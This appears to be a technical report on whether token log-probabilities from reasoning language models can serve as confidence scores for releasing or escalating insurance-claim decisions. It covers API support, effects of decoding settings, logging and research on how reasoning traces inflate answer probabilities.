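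DeepInfra, one of the companies that host open-weight models for others, offers log-probabilities for each generated token, with up to 20 alternatives. Many servers separate the trace from the answer. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser* describes one setting that puts the trace in its own field and another that turns reasoning on for models such as Qwen3. If a server splits the text but returns a single list of log-probabilities, the first entry may belong to the trace. The team can check by joining the returned tokens and comparing the result with the answer text.

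### OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return log-probabilities only when the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it responds, is "none". The older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano return an error at any setting if log-probabilities are requested. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer describes losing a confidence score for this reason after moving from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

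OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the same rule. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two can't return log-probabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol became available on 17 November 2026, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave log-probabilities out of requests to these models and to replace "none" with "low". An insurer that upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol would lose its log-probability score.

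OpenAI does not expose log-probabilities for the hidden reasoning trace. Its API reference attaches them to the assistant's messages and offers the reasoning tokens only in encrypted form. On a model that allows a reasoning effort of "none", a team can use that setting and prompt the model to write out its steps in the message, as OpenAI recommends for GPT-5.2. The log-probabilities then cover both the steps and the answer. This set-up differs from built-in reasoning, so an error rate measured on one does not apply to the other.

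Forum users also report gaps at the "none" setting. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer found in January 2026 that both models returned an empty list whenever the request forced the output into a JSON schema, a fixed template of named fields, while GPT-4.1 still returned values. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user got the chosen token's log-probability from every model tested, but asking for two or more alternatives caused a server error on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. Without alternatives, a team can still compute the product or the geometric mean, but not the entropy-based first-token score or the normalised label probability.

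### Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform on 16 July 2025. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) demonstrated them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 1 to 20 alternatives per token. Dong suggested sending cases where the top options have similar probabilities to human reviewers.

Support has since become unreliable, although the evidence comes from Google's developer forum rather than its documentation. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user's requests to the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews had worked until that day, when they began to return an error stating that the models did not support log-probabilities. Later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug. Someone replied that it was working as intended and that 3.X models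 no longer return log-probabilities, but the thread does not show whether that person works for Google.

Reports about Gemini 2.5 conflict. J_Kvt found that 2.5 Flash still worked, but a user in the earlier thread wrote that 2.5 had stopped working too. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, another developer reported that the same code for 2.5 Flash worked one day and failed the next. A team that still depends on 2.5 Flash should test it daily and have a fallback ready.

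It is less clear whether DeepSeek's current models return log-probabilities. DeepSeek documented that requesting them from its older model, deepseek-reasoner, would trigger an error. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, which covers the V4 models, lists several settings that have no effect during reasoning but does not mention log-probabilities, so it does not establish whether V4 returns them. The trace arrives as text in a separate field, and developers can switch reasoning off, so a team can find out with one test request in each mode. A team using Anthropic's Claude should likewise check the current API reference for a log-probability field and send a test request before designing a rule around one.

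| Model | Trace | Answer after reasoning | Answer with reasoning off | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model run locally | yes | yes | yes, if reasoning can be switched off | depends on the server program |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | no | no | no | OpenAI documentation |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | no | no | yes, with gaps reported | OpenAI documentation, forum |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | no | no | yes | OpenAI documentation |
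| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | no | no such setting | OpenAI documentation |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | no | no | no such setting | OpenAI documentation, November 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | unconfirmed | unreliable | unreliable | Google announcement, July 2025; later forum reports |
| Gemini 3 to 3.6 | no | no | no | forum only |
| DeepSeek V4 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | DeepSeek documentation |

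### What changes the number without changing the question

Even when an interface returns log-probabilities, the same model can produce different numbers for the same claim. Temperature is the most common reason. It is a setting T that divides every logit before the softmax:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose "covered" and "excluded" are the only likely tokens and their logits differ by 2. At a temperature of 1, "covered" has a probability of 0.88. At 0.5, the scaled gap doubles to 4 and the probability rises to 0.98. With a cut-off of 0.90, the insurer would withhold the answer at a temperature of 1 and release it at 0.5, even though the model's logits are the same.

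With only two possible tokens, a team could correct for temperature by moving the cut-off, since 0.90 at a temperature of 1 corresponds to 0.988 at 0.5. With three or more, no single adjustment to the cut-off will always work, because temperature can also change which claim scores higher. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, one claim has label probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and another has 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, so the first scores higher. At 0.5, their leading labels have probabilities of 0.69 and 0.75, so the second scores higher.

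The temperature setting affects the reported log-probabilities only if the server computes them after applying it. Some software computes them before. To find out which, a team can send the same prompt at temperatures of 1 and 0.5, with reasoning off and no other sampling restrictions, and measure the gap between the two highest log-probabilities at the first generated token. If the gap is twice as large at 0.5, the reported values include the temperature, because the softmax denominator cancels and leaves the logit gap divided by the temperature. If the gap stays the same, the server either reports the values before applying the temperature or ignores the setting.

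Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens before the model picks one. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen value p. Google Cloud's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, a guide to generation settings, gives the example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a top-p of 0.5, the model chooses between the first two. If the server then reports rescaled probabilities, the first token's value rises from 0.3 to 0.6. In the burst-pipe example, where "covered" has a probability of 0.91, a top-p of 0.9 would leave it as the only candidate, with a reported probability of 1. At a temperature of 0, every chosen token has a reported probability of 1 if the server reports values after sampling, so the score carries no information.

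Forced output formats also work by blocking every token that would break the format. If the server rescales the probabilities before reporting them, the insurer gets only the normalised label probability and can't see how much probability the labels originally had. A schema also adds brackets and field names, which the software has to skip like any other formatting.

Dong's example forces a choice between "Positive", "Negative" and "Neutral", and its illustrative log-probabilities convert to probabilities of 0.008, 0.004 and 0.979. These add up to 0.99, so they have not been rescaled to sum to 1 over the three complete labels. The missing 1% could belong to blocked tokens or to permitted fragments such as "Neu". Dong also suggests measuring ambiguity by the difference between the top two log-probabilities. Rescaling doesn't change this difference as long as both tokens are kept, but temperature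 does.

Quantisation, which stores the model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, changes the logits. If a gap of 2.2 between two logits widens to 2.3, the probability rises from 0.900 to 0.909, but if it narrows to 2.1, the probability falls to 0.891, which is below the cut-off. A host may serve a quantised version under the model's ordinary name, so scores from two hosts may not be interchangeable.

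Identical requests can return slightly different log-probabilities. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order may depend on what other requests the server is processing. Google Cloud warns that some variation remains possible at a temperature of 0, and that fixing the random seed gives only a best-effort match. The direct effect on a probability is usually small, but if two tokens in the trace are almost tied, it can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the trace may then differ. A team can run the same hundred claims several times and count how many switch between release and escalation.

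### What to log

An auditor needs enough information to recompute the score and explain why it changed, but the model may not run with the settings the team requested. DeepSeek accepts a temperature setting during reasoning but ignores it, so a log entry of "temperature 0" would be misleading. According to the V4-Pro documentation, a request for "low" effort ran at "high". DeepSeek announced that it would change this mapping in August 2026, so the same request could involve a different amount of reasoning before and after that date.

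| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact model identifier, host, date and time; for a local model, also the server version and quantisation |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, truncation, seed, reasoning effort and output format, both requested and actually applied where known |
| Prompt | The complete text sent, including system instructions and policy documents |
| Token positions | All returned tokens in order, where the trace ends, and the start and end of the answer span |
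| Alternatives | How many the team requested, how many arrived, and their log-probabilities |
| Missing values | Whether the field was absent, empty or contained a placeholder, along with any error message |
| Score | The formula, the code version, the unrounded result and the action taken |

The raw log-probabilities matter more than the final score because the team can use them to compute a different score later. If the file contains only "0.92", nobody can tell whether the number is a probability or an entropy-based score.

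### When the score is missing

Missing log-probabilities can produce a score of perfect confidence. If the interface returns an empty list, as developers reported for GPT-5.2 with a forced schema, code that sums the list gets 0. Exponentiating 0 gives 1, so the system releases the answer at any cut-off. Averaging an empty list may instead produce an undefined value, for which every comparison with the cut-off is false. A rule written as "release if the score is at least 0.90" would withhold the answer, but "withhold if the score is below 0.90" would release it.

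The system should therefore check that it has a valid log-probability for every token the score needs, and escalate the claim if it doesn't. It can't rely on error messages, because in the forum tests of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, requests that set only the number of alternatives succeeded but returned no log-probabilities. It should also treat placeholders such as −9999, which developers have seen in OpenAI responses, as missing, because a single one would dominate any average.

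Retrying is reasonable after a temporary server error, but the second request produces a new answer. If the first answer was "covered" without a score and the second is "excluded" with a score of 0.95, the system can't apply the 0.95 to the first. A retry that drops the request for log-probabilities is worse. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer using Gemini reached a daily limit on requests with log-probabilities after three calls, and the error message included a suggestion to remove the log-probabilities. Code that does this automatically will get an answer without a score to compare with the cut-off.

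Escalation works when log-probabilities are occasionally missing, but if the provider withdraws them altogether, every claim goes to a handler. The insurer can then move to an open-weight model or use a signal that needs no probabilities, such as agreement across samples. Either change requires new tests and a new cut-off.

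## How written reasoning changes the probability of the answer

An answer's log-probability after the reasoning trace can be high simply because the trace has already settled on that answer, an effect called answer conditioning. If the burst-pipe trace ends with "the damage was sudden, so the exclusion does not apply", the word "covered" is very likely to come next, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

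### One trace out of many

Because token sampling is normally random, a reasoning model can write different traces for the same claim, and these can end in different answers. Let q be the question, r a trace and a an answer. Before the model has written anything, the probability that it will end at a is

p(a | q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

The probability that a model gives answer a to question q is the average of p(a | q, r) over every reasoning trace r it could write, weighted by the probability of each trace. After a run, the software reads p(a | q, r) for only the trace the model wrote, which is one of the values in that average.

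Suppose the model could write only ten traces for a claim, all equally likely. Six end in answer A, "covered", and four in answer B, "excluded". After each trace, the model gives that trace's answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. Then

p(A | q) = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

Every run produces a score of 0.99, although the model's overall probability for A is only about 0.6. An insurer that runs the model once will see either "covered" or "excluded" with a score of 0.99, and will release either answer if the cut-off is 0.90. A second claim on which all ten traces end in "covered" would also score 0.99, so the insurer can't use the score to distinguish the two claims.

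Entropy shows how much of the doubt is missing from the score. The model's total uncertainty about the answer splits into two parts:

H(answer | q) = average of H(answer | q, r) + I(answer; trace | q)

The total uncertainty about the answer has two parts. The first is the uncertainty that remains once the trace is written. The second, called mutual information, is the uncertainty about which answer the trace will lead to. In the example, the total is 0.674, of which 0.056 remains after the trace and 0.618 comes from the choice of trace. A score read after a single trace reflects only the 0.056, about 8% of the total.

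The 0.598 is an average across the model's traces. Estimating it takes repeated runs, which is the idea behind agreement across samples. The average is not the probability that the policy covers the pipe, because all of the traces can make the same mistake. It also isn't the number the team would get by switching reasoning off, because the model would then answer without a trace.

The example also assumes that the model gives its answer the same probability after every trace. If that probability tended to be 0.8 for doubtful claims and 0.99 for clear ones, a single score would still be useful. The derivation shows how the score can fail, but tests are needed to measure how often this happens.

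### How far the trace fixes the answer

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) separated the influence of the trace from that of the model by giving seven reasoning models one another's traces. Some questions were about whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had answered each question. On one of the three question sets, the source of the trace explained 99% of the variance in accuracy between pairings, so the model that read the trace and gave the answer made almost no difference.

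Most of this influence came at the end of the trace. When Chen and colleagues cut the traces off at different points, the trace explained 38% of the variance after eight of its ten segments, 65% after nine and 99.5% after all ten. They attribute the jump to the explicit conclusion that often ends a trace, but their evidence for this is anecdotal. On another question set, the trace's influence grew more gradually.

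The trace had much less effect on how the model divided the remaining probability. Chen and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with the shares of people who chose each option. The model explained 83% of the variance in how far the two diverged, and the trace explained 9%. After a trace that concludes "covered", the split between "excluded" and "partly" may therefore mostly reflect the model's prior tendencies. An insurer shouldn't read a runner-up at 0.008 as a sign of how seriously the model considered that option in the trace. Reasoning did, however, bring the probabilities closer to the human answers in 19 of 21 combinations of model and question set.

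Some traces do not determine the answer. *TrAC* (2026) describes a method that takes a finished trace and asks the model again for a short answer, without a new trace. The second answer matched the first for 87.6% of correct traces but only 24.7% of incorrect ones. If every trace determined its answer, both figures would be close to 100%. If an insurer's model were right on 70% of claims and these rates held, the first answer would be correct on 89% of claims where the two answers matched and 28% of claims where they differed. The rates on real claims could be quite different, but the result suggests that the model is sometimes still uncertain after the trace, and that a team can measure this uncertainty with little extra computation.

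A model can also settle on an answer before it has done much reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, measured confidence in the final answer after each step of a trace. In one test, they gave the model the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by the correct answer. They called a response a shortcut if the model got the question right with the hint and wrong without it. In shortcut responses, confidence was often high from the early steps, while in the others it rose gradually. With a 3-billion-parameter model, a measure based on this pattern detected shortcuts with an AUROC of 0.784 on mathematics problems but only 0.637 on code problems.

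An insurer could create the same problem by including a claims handler's note such as "looks like a slow leak to me" in the prompt. The model might immediately assign that answer a high probability and then generate plausible reasoning for it. An easy claim would also produce high early confidence, so this is not always a warning sign. Zhang, Liu and colleagues selected difficult mathematics problems, for which an early answer is more suspicious.

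### The loss of ranking ability in vision-language models

If all scores rose by the same amount, raising the cut-off to match would prevent any harm. Answer conditioning is a more serious problem if it makes the scores worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested whether it does in *The Cost of Reasoning*, using vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

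Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio. To compute it, one removes answers in order of score, lowest first, and plots the error rate against the share removed. A good score removes wrong answers early, so the curve falls quickly. The ratio compares the gain over random removal with the gain from a perfect ranking:

PRR = (area between the random curve and the score's curve) / (area between the random curve and the perfect curve)

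The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for random removal, and negative for a score that tends to remove correct answers first. It is about 0.48 for the ten invented claims, if the error rate at each step is the share of remaining answers that are wrong. The ratio is useful here because it is largely independent of the model's accuracy, which reasoning also changes.

Welch and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning, the same model prompted to think step by step, and a separate "thinking" variant trained to reason. Each cell below gives accuracy, followed by the ratio for the answer probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer span.

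| Question set | No reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Thinking variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 63.6%, 0.432 | 70.4%, 0.219 | 80.3%, 0.011 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions) | 38.1%, 0.450 | 46.0%, 0.123 | 56.6%, 0.357 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 55.9%, 0.525 | 52.1%, 0.241 | 56.0%, 0.110 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds of cats and dogs) | 79.3%, 0.710 | 76.2%, 0.231 | 77.2%, 0.120 |

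On MathVista the thinking variant was right far more often, but its answer probability separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance. Length normalisation didn't help; the ratio for the normalised score fell from 0.406 to −0.050. The thinking variant has different parameters, so its training may account for some of the loss. But the ratio also fell by about half or more on every set in the prompted comparison, where the parameters were the same.

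MMMU-Pro is a partial exception. The thinking variant lost only 0.093 there, while the original model lost 0.326 on the same questions when prompted to reason. When Welch and colleagues averaged the answer's log-probability over ten runs of the thinking variant, the ratio on MMMU-Pro was 0.556, higher than the 0.447 without reasoning. The same averaging gave only 0.036 on MathVista, so it does not work on every benchmark.

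Reasoning sometimes reduced wrong answers even where it weakened the ranking. Welch and colleagues measured the share of all questions that a system would answer wrongly, averaged over every level of coverage. With the thinking variant, this share fell from 0.143 to 0.104 on MathVista and from 0.264 to 0.174 on MMMU-Pro, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss in ranking. The share rose on the other two sets, where accuracy fell or barely improved. An insurer that turns reasoning on could therefore make fewer mistakes but find it harder to identify those that remain.

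The calibration error of the answer probability also rose in 13 of the 16 combinations of four models and four question sets, in one case from 0.047 to 0.200.

### Testing for answer conditioning

Welch and colleagues edited traces on OK-VQA to test whether the trace itself caused the loss. They took about 3,900 questions for which the final answer appeared word for word in the trace and masked each appearance. They then recomputed the probability of the same final answer, so accuracy could not change. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

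| Input before the answer | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.141 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 |
| Trace with mentions of the answer masked | 0.475 |
| No reasoning | 0.498 |

Masking the mentions of the answer restored most of the lost ranking ability, while random masking restored little. This is good evidence that explicit statements of the answer cause much of the problem on these questions. The evidence is weaker for mathematics. On MathVista, masking the answer raised the ratio only from 0.115 to 0.200, far below the 0.522 without reasoning. Random masking lowered it to −0.032, possibly because it destroyed numbers and steps that the solution depended on. A trace can also lead firmly to an answer without stating it, and masking the answer's exact words doesn't remove that effect.

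Two other checks support the same conclusion. On MathVista, Welch and colleagues measured the probability of the final answer at successive points in the trace and found that it rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. The probability was also higher in traces that mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers. Trace length was not the cause, because confidence was lower in longer traces.

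In a small test on 200 MathVista questions, Welch and colleagues had the model reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation. After the first round, the log-probabilities of its answers rose almost to 0, which is close to certainty, with no corresponding gain in accuracy. A team that asks for a second answer, as in *TrAC*, therefore has to remove the first answer from the prompt, because the model may otherwise just copy it.

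### Multiple-choice questions without images

Text-only models show similar overconfidence, so these problems are not limited to models that misread a picture and then reason correctly from the mistake. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. They asked each model to reply with only a letter, and then to reason in at least three steps before giving the letter.

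All seven models gave their chosen option a higher average probability after reasoning, and the rise was larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. This may be partly because correct answers already had higher probabilities and so had less room to rise. Calibration error increased for five models but fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy had also improved. Fu, Conde and colleagues also looked at only the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the probability of these unchanged answers, and calibration error rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

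*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports an even stronger effect in models trained to reason. The researchers used a weighted sum of six signals to predict which answers were correct. The log-probability of the answer tokens had a negative weight in all four reasoning models, so higher confidence in an answer lowered the predicted chance that it was correct. The weight was positive in three of four models without reasoning. Switching reasoning on in one 8-billion-parameter model changed the weight from +0.129 to −0.176.

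A signal that is useful alone can get a negative weight if it overlaps with the formula's five other signals, so a negative weight doesn't necessarily mean that confident answers are wrong more often. But it does mean that a team can't fit such a formula with reasoning off and use it with reasoning on, because one of its terms may then move the result in the wrong direction.

### Strict cut-offs and polarised scores

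A score averaged over all cut-offs can hide how a model performs at the one a system uses. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) used very strict cut-offs to test models that classify text as safe or unsafe, and models that check whether an answer is faithful to a source document. They raised the cut-off until the false-positive rate was no more than 1%, then measured recall. In the safety task, the false-positive rate is the share of safe texts flagged as unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts caught.

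The insurer would need the same calculation if it rejected claims automatically. The insurer might require that the system wrongly reject no more than 1% of valid claims, then calculate how many of the excluded claims the system could still reject without a handler.

Chegini and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for safety classification. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%, but at a 1% false-positive rate, reasoning lowered its recall (the share of unsafe texts it catches) from 40.0% to 13.8%.

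This happens because reasoning pushes the scores towards 0 or 1. Without reasoning, many of the classifier's probabilities for "unsafe" were between 0.3 and 0.7, including those for texts it misclassified. With reasoning, most were below 0.1 or above 0.9, again including those for misclassified texts. At the default cut-off of 0.5, the reasoning classifier flagged 15.3% of safe texts. Reducing this to 1% requires a cut-off high enough to remove about 14 of every 15 false alarms. Because the false alarms and the correct detections both score close to 1, a cut-off that high also removes most of the correct detections.

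Chegini and colleagues traced one false alarm, in which the model's probability that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% at the start of its reasoning to 99% at the end. Averages over many false alarms rose in the same way. Texts that end as false alarms must have a high final probability, so this rise is weaker evidence than it seems. The measurements on MathVista are more informative because they include both right and wrong answers.

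Models trained to reason had the same problem. Chegini and colleagues switched off these models' reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section. The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over the test sets for each task.

| Model | Safety, off | Safety, on | Faithfulness, off | Faithfulness, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 31.7% | 8.1% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| K2-Think | 39.8% | 16.1% | 54.4% | 53.3% |
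| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 32B | 39.9% | 22.3% | 51.3% | 35.0% |

Reasoning barely reduced K2-Think's performance on the faithfulness task, and it clearly helped on some individual test sets. On CovidQA, which uses questions about the coronavirus, it raised QwQ-32B's recall from 26.6% to 70.6%. The model's false alarm rate there was only 2.4% at the default cut-off, so a strict cut-off had few false alarms to remove.

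The results also depend on how strict the limit on the false-positive rate is. On the faithfulness task as a whole, QwQ-32B had a higher AUROC with reasoning (0.921) than without it (0.889). But at a 1% false-positive rate, its recall was much lower with reasoning. At 3% the two modes were about equal, and at 5% recall was 69.1% with reasoning and 65.6% without. A team that could tolerate only a 1% false-positive rate would therefore choose the wrong mode if it compared only AUROCs.

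### Stated confidence and the average of both modes

If reasoning makes token probabilities less useful, a team might use stated confidence instead. Chegini and colleagues compared the two on QwQ-32B, using the same prompt for both. At a 1% false-positive rate, reasoning lowered recall from 30.6% to 16.8% with token probabilities and raised it from 10.0% to 15.5% with stated confidence, leaving the two nearly level. (The 16.8% is higher than the 8.1% in the table above because the prompts differ.)

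On several test sets, stated confidence had a recall of zero when at most 1% of safe texts could be flagged. A model tends to repeat a few round numbers, so many texts share the same score. If more than 1% of the safe texts get the highest score, any cut-off that catches unsafe texts will also flag too many safe ones.

Averaging the two modes sometimes worked better than using either alone. Chegini and colleagues gave equal weight to each label's probability with reasoning off and with reasoning on. On CovidQA, this gave QwQ-32B a recall of 79.2%, higher than in either single mode. In the safety tests with five models not trained to reason, the average gave slightly higher recall than the better single mode for three models and lower recall for two. One of those two was Qwen2.5-32B, which reached 33.0% with the average and 36.1% without reasoning.

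In another test, the prompt instructed the model to answer "unsafe" only when it was at least a given percentage certain. With the threshold set at 90%, QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning on rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, a set of user messages to a chatbot. Turning reasoning off still gave better results overall. The instruction is easy to try, but it changes the scores, so it requires a new cut-off.

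### Evidence that reasoning helps

Jurayj and colleagues found a more favourable pattern on their thirty problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They set DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1 reasoning limits of 500 to 8,000 tokens, in steps of 100. If a model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. As DeepSeek-R1-32B reasoned for longer, its average confidence in its correct answers rose, even though it was solving more problems.

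When a wrong answer lost as many points as a correct one gained, releasing only answers with that confidence above 0.95 substantially improved both models' total scores. Without the cut-off or the penalty, the two models improved about equally as the reasoning limit rose, but with both in place, DeepSeek-R1-32B did much better at the higher limits. The confidence after reasoning must therefore have contained some information about which answers were right.

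The improvement in the penalised score is better evidence of this than rising confidence in correct answers, which would not be enough because confidence in wrong answers might rise as well. Jurayj and colleagues present the 0.95 cut-off as a simple demonstration and do not claim that it is the best value or that answer probability is the best measure of confidence.

Other favourable results come from tracking the answer's probability over the course of the trace. *PiCSAR* (2025) computes the log-probability of the final answer after every sentence and counts a sentence as a peak if this value exceeds the 95th percentile of values from correct traces for the same problem. Responses with more peaks per sentence were more often right, while the lowest-ranked responses were much longer and less accurate. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that uncertainty falls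 along both correct and incorrect traces, but differently in certain stretches. The shape of the decline strongly predicted correctness on mathematical and logical problems. Earlier steps can therefore reveal differences that a last-step score of 0.99 hides, provided the team can read log-probabilities for the trace.

### Why the studies disagree

Jurayj and colleagues tested only thirty problems, so each one changes accuracy by more than three percentage points, and the result could look quite different on another thirty. Testing the same problems at 76 different limits doesn't make the sample larger. Small samples also affect strict false-positive limits. With 1,000 safe texts, the cut-off for a 1% limit depends on the ten that score highest, so a few unusual texts can move it considerably.

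The type of task only partly explains whether reasoning makes the scores better or worse. MathVista is a mathematics test, yet the thinking variant's ratio there fell almost to zero. Its questions require reading an image, and correct algebra will not expose a misread diagram. An insurer could have a similar problem if the model misreads a policy date and then reasons correctly from it.

The studies also differ in what they compare. Welch et al. and Chegini et al. compare reasoning with no reasoning, while Jurayj et al. compare longer reasoning with shorter and interrupt the model at the limit. If the model has not reached a conclusion by then, it has to spread its probability over many three-digit numbers. A low score would then identify unfinished work, which is a real reason to abstain, but it would be much less informative about errors in finished traces. This explanation fits the set-up,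 but none of the studies tests it directly.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the measures. A penalised score improves when the model gets more answers right, even if its confidence ranks them no better. The prediction rejection ratio largely excludes that gain. On MathVista, the model gave fewer wrong answers over the range of coverage, but its confidence ranked the answers much less well. The AIME result could reflect the same combination, so it does not contradict the finding that reasoning weakens the confidence score.

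The evidence suggests that an answer's probability is usually less useful after the model has reasoned, especially when that probability is close to 1. The exceptions are large enough that a team would need to test whether this holds for its own task.

### Scoring before and after reasoning

The insurer can run its labelled claims in both modes, where its model allows it, and save three numbers for each claim:

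- the probability of the answer the model gives with reasoning off;
- the probability of the answer it gives after a trace;
- the probability that the model with reasoning off gives to the answer it later reaches with reasoning on.

The third number, the probability that the model with reasoning off gives to the final answer, is easy to get when the answers come from a fixed list. If the model gives "covered" 0.30 and "excluded" 0.70 with reasoning off, then concludes "covered" at 0.99 after a trace, the third number is 0.30. The answer changed during the trace. That may be a warning, or the trace may have corrected a mistake, as when the model works out a waiting period that it had guessed wrongly. The team has to count errors separately for claims where the two modes agree and claims where they don't. A probability of 0.99 before reasoning also needs checking when the prompt contains someone's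 opinion of the claim.

The team can then compare the score before reasoning, the score after it and their average, using the same claims and the answers it would actually release. AUROC or the prediction rejection ratio will show which score ranks answers best overall. The error rate at the coverage the insurer needs is more useful, because a different score may be best near a strict cut-off. If reasoning improves accuracy but makes the score after it less reliable, the insurer can release the answer reached with reasoning and use the average to decide which claims go to a handler, provided this works on the labelled cases.

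Scores close to 1 need more decimal places than usual, because after reasoning the cut-off may have to fall between values such as 0.99 and 0.9999, which correspond to odds of 99 to 1 and 9,999 to 1. Chegini and colleagues plotted log(p / (1 − p)), which makes such differences visible without changing the ranking of the scores.

Each reasoning mode and effort setting needs its own cut-off. Suppose that, with reasoning off, 600 of 1,000 labelled claims score at least 0.90 and 30 of those are wrong, an error rate of 5%. With reasoning on, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, but 940 claims now score at least 0.90 and 94 of those are wrong. The error rate among answers released at the same cut-off is now 10%, twice the rate the insurer accepted, even though the model is more accurate overall.

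## Adding other signals of doubt

Welch et al. and Chegini et al. found that an answer's log-probability is often less useful after a model has reasoned, so a team may want a second signal before it releases a claim. Some signals require running the model ten more times. Others need at most one extra token, but require labelled answers or access to the model's internals.

### What each signal measures and costs

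To measure agreement across samples, the insurer runs the model ten more times on the same claim. If seven runs end in "covered", two in "excluded" and one in "partly", a released answer of "covered" gets an agreement score of 0.7. The model writes a new trace for each run, so the check takes about ten times as much compute as the original answer.

Semantic entropy uses the same ten runs and, like semantic agreement, groups the answers by meaning, but it then calculates the entropy of the groups' shares. Zhang and colleagues put two answers in the same group only if each implies the other. Ten different wordings can require checking 45 pairs in both directions, while fixed labels require no such checks. The entropy in the example is 0.80, and it would be 0 if all ten runs agreed. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer the system releases. If the original run had ended in "excluded", the entropy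 would still be 0.80, but the agreement would be 0.2. A team that uses semantic entropy should therefore check that the released answer belongs to the largest group.

For self-assessment, the software makes one short call, sending the question and the proposed answer in a new prompt and asking whether the answer is true. The score, called P(True), is the probability of "True" normalised over "True" and "False". Zhang and colleagues leave the trace out of the new prompt, which seems wise because the trace consists of arguments for the answer. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) presents the two replies as lettered options, then makes a second call with their order reversed and averages the two scores, in case the model favours one letter.

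Stated confidence costs only a few tokens in the same response and works even if the provider returns no log-probabilities.

A classifier can also look for doubt in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Zhang and colleagues take the activations h at the last token of the response and fit a logistic regression, which learns weights w and a constant b from answers marked right or wrong:

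p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The classifier needs no further calls and almost no computation, but the team must be able to read the model's activations, which in practice means running an open-weight model. Training the classifier also requires labelled answers, and Zhang and colleagues used up to 10,000 questions per set.

An external check compares the answer with something outside the model. Without calling a model, the insurer's software can recompute a payout, confirm that the date of the leak falls within the policy period, or search the policy for the clause that the model quotes. Such a check can catch an error even when the answer scores high, but only the kind of error it looks for. For example, the search can confirm that a quoted exclusion is in the policy, but not that it applies to the burst pipe.

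| Signal | Extra model calls per claim | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across samples | 10 full runs | nothing |
| Semantic entropy | 10 full runs | a way to compare meanings |
| P(True) | 1 short call, or 2 with the options swapped | log-probabilities |
| Stated confidence | 0, or 1 if asked separately | nothing |
| Activation classifier | 0 | activations and labelled answers |
| External check | 0 for plain code, 1 or more for a second model | a fact that can be checked |

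### How well the signals find wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues compared three of these signals in nine settings, pairing each of three models with each of three sets of factual questions. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all of them reasoned before answering. In each setting, the researchers withheld the same number of answers with each signal and measured the share of those answers that were wrong.

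| Signal | Withheld answers that were wrong, average of nine settings |
|---|---|
| Mean answer log-probability | 59.47% |
| P(True) | 74.84% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.64% |

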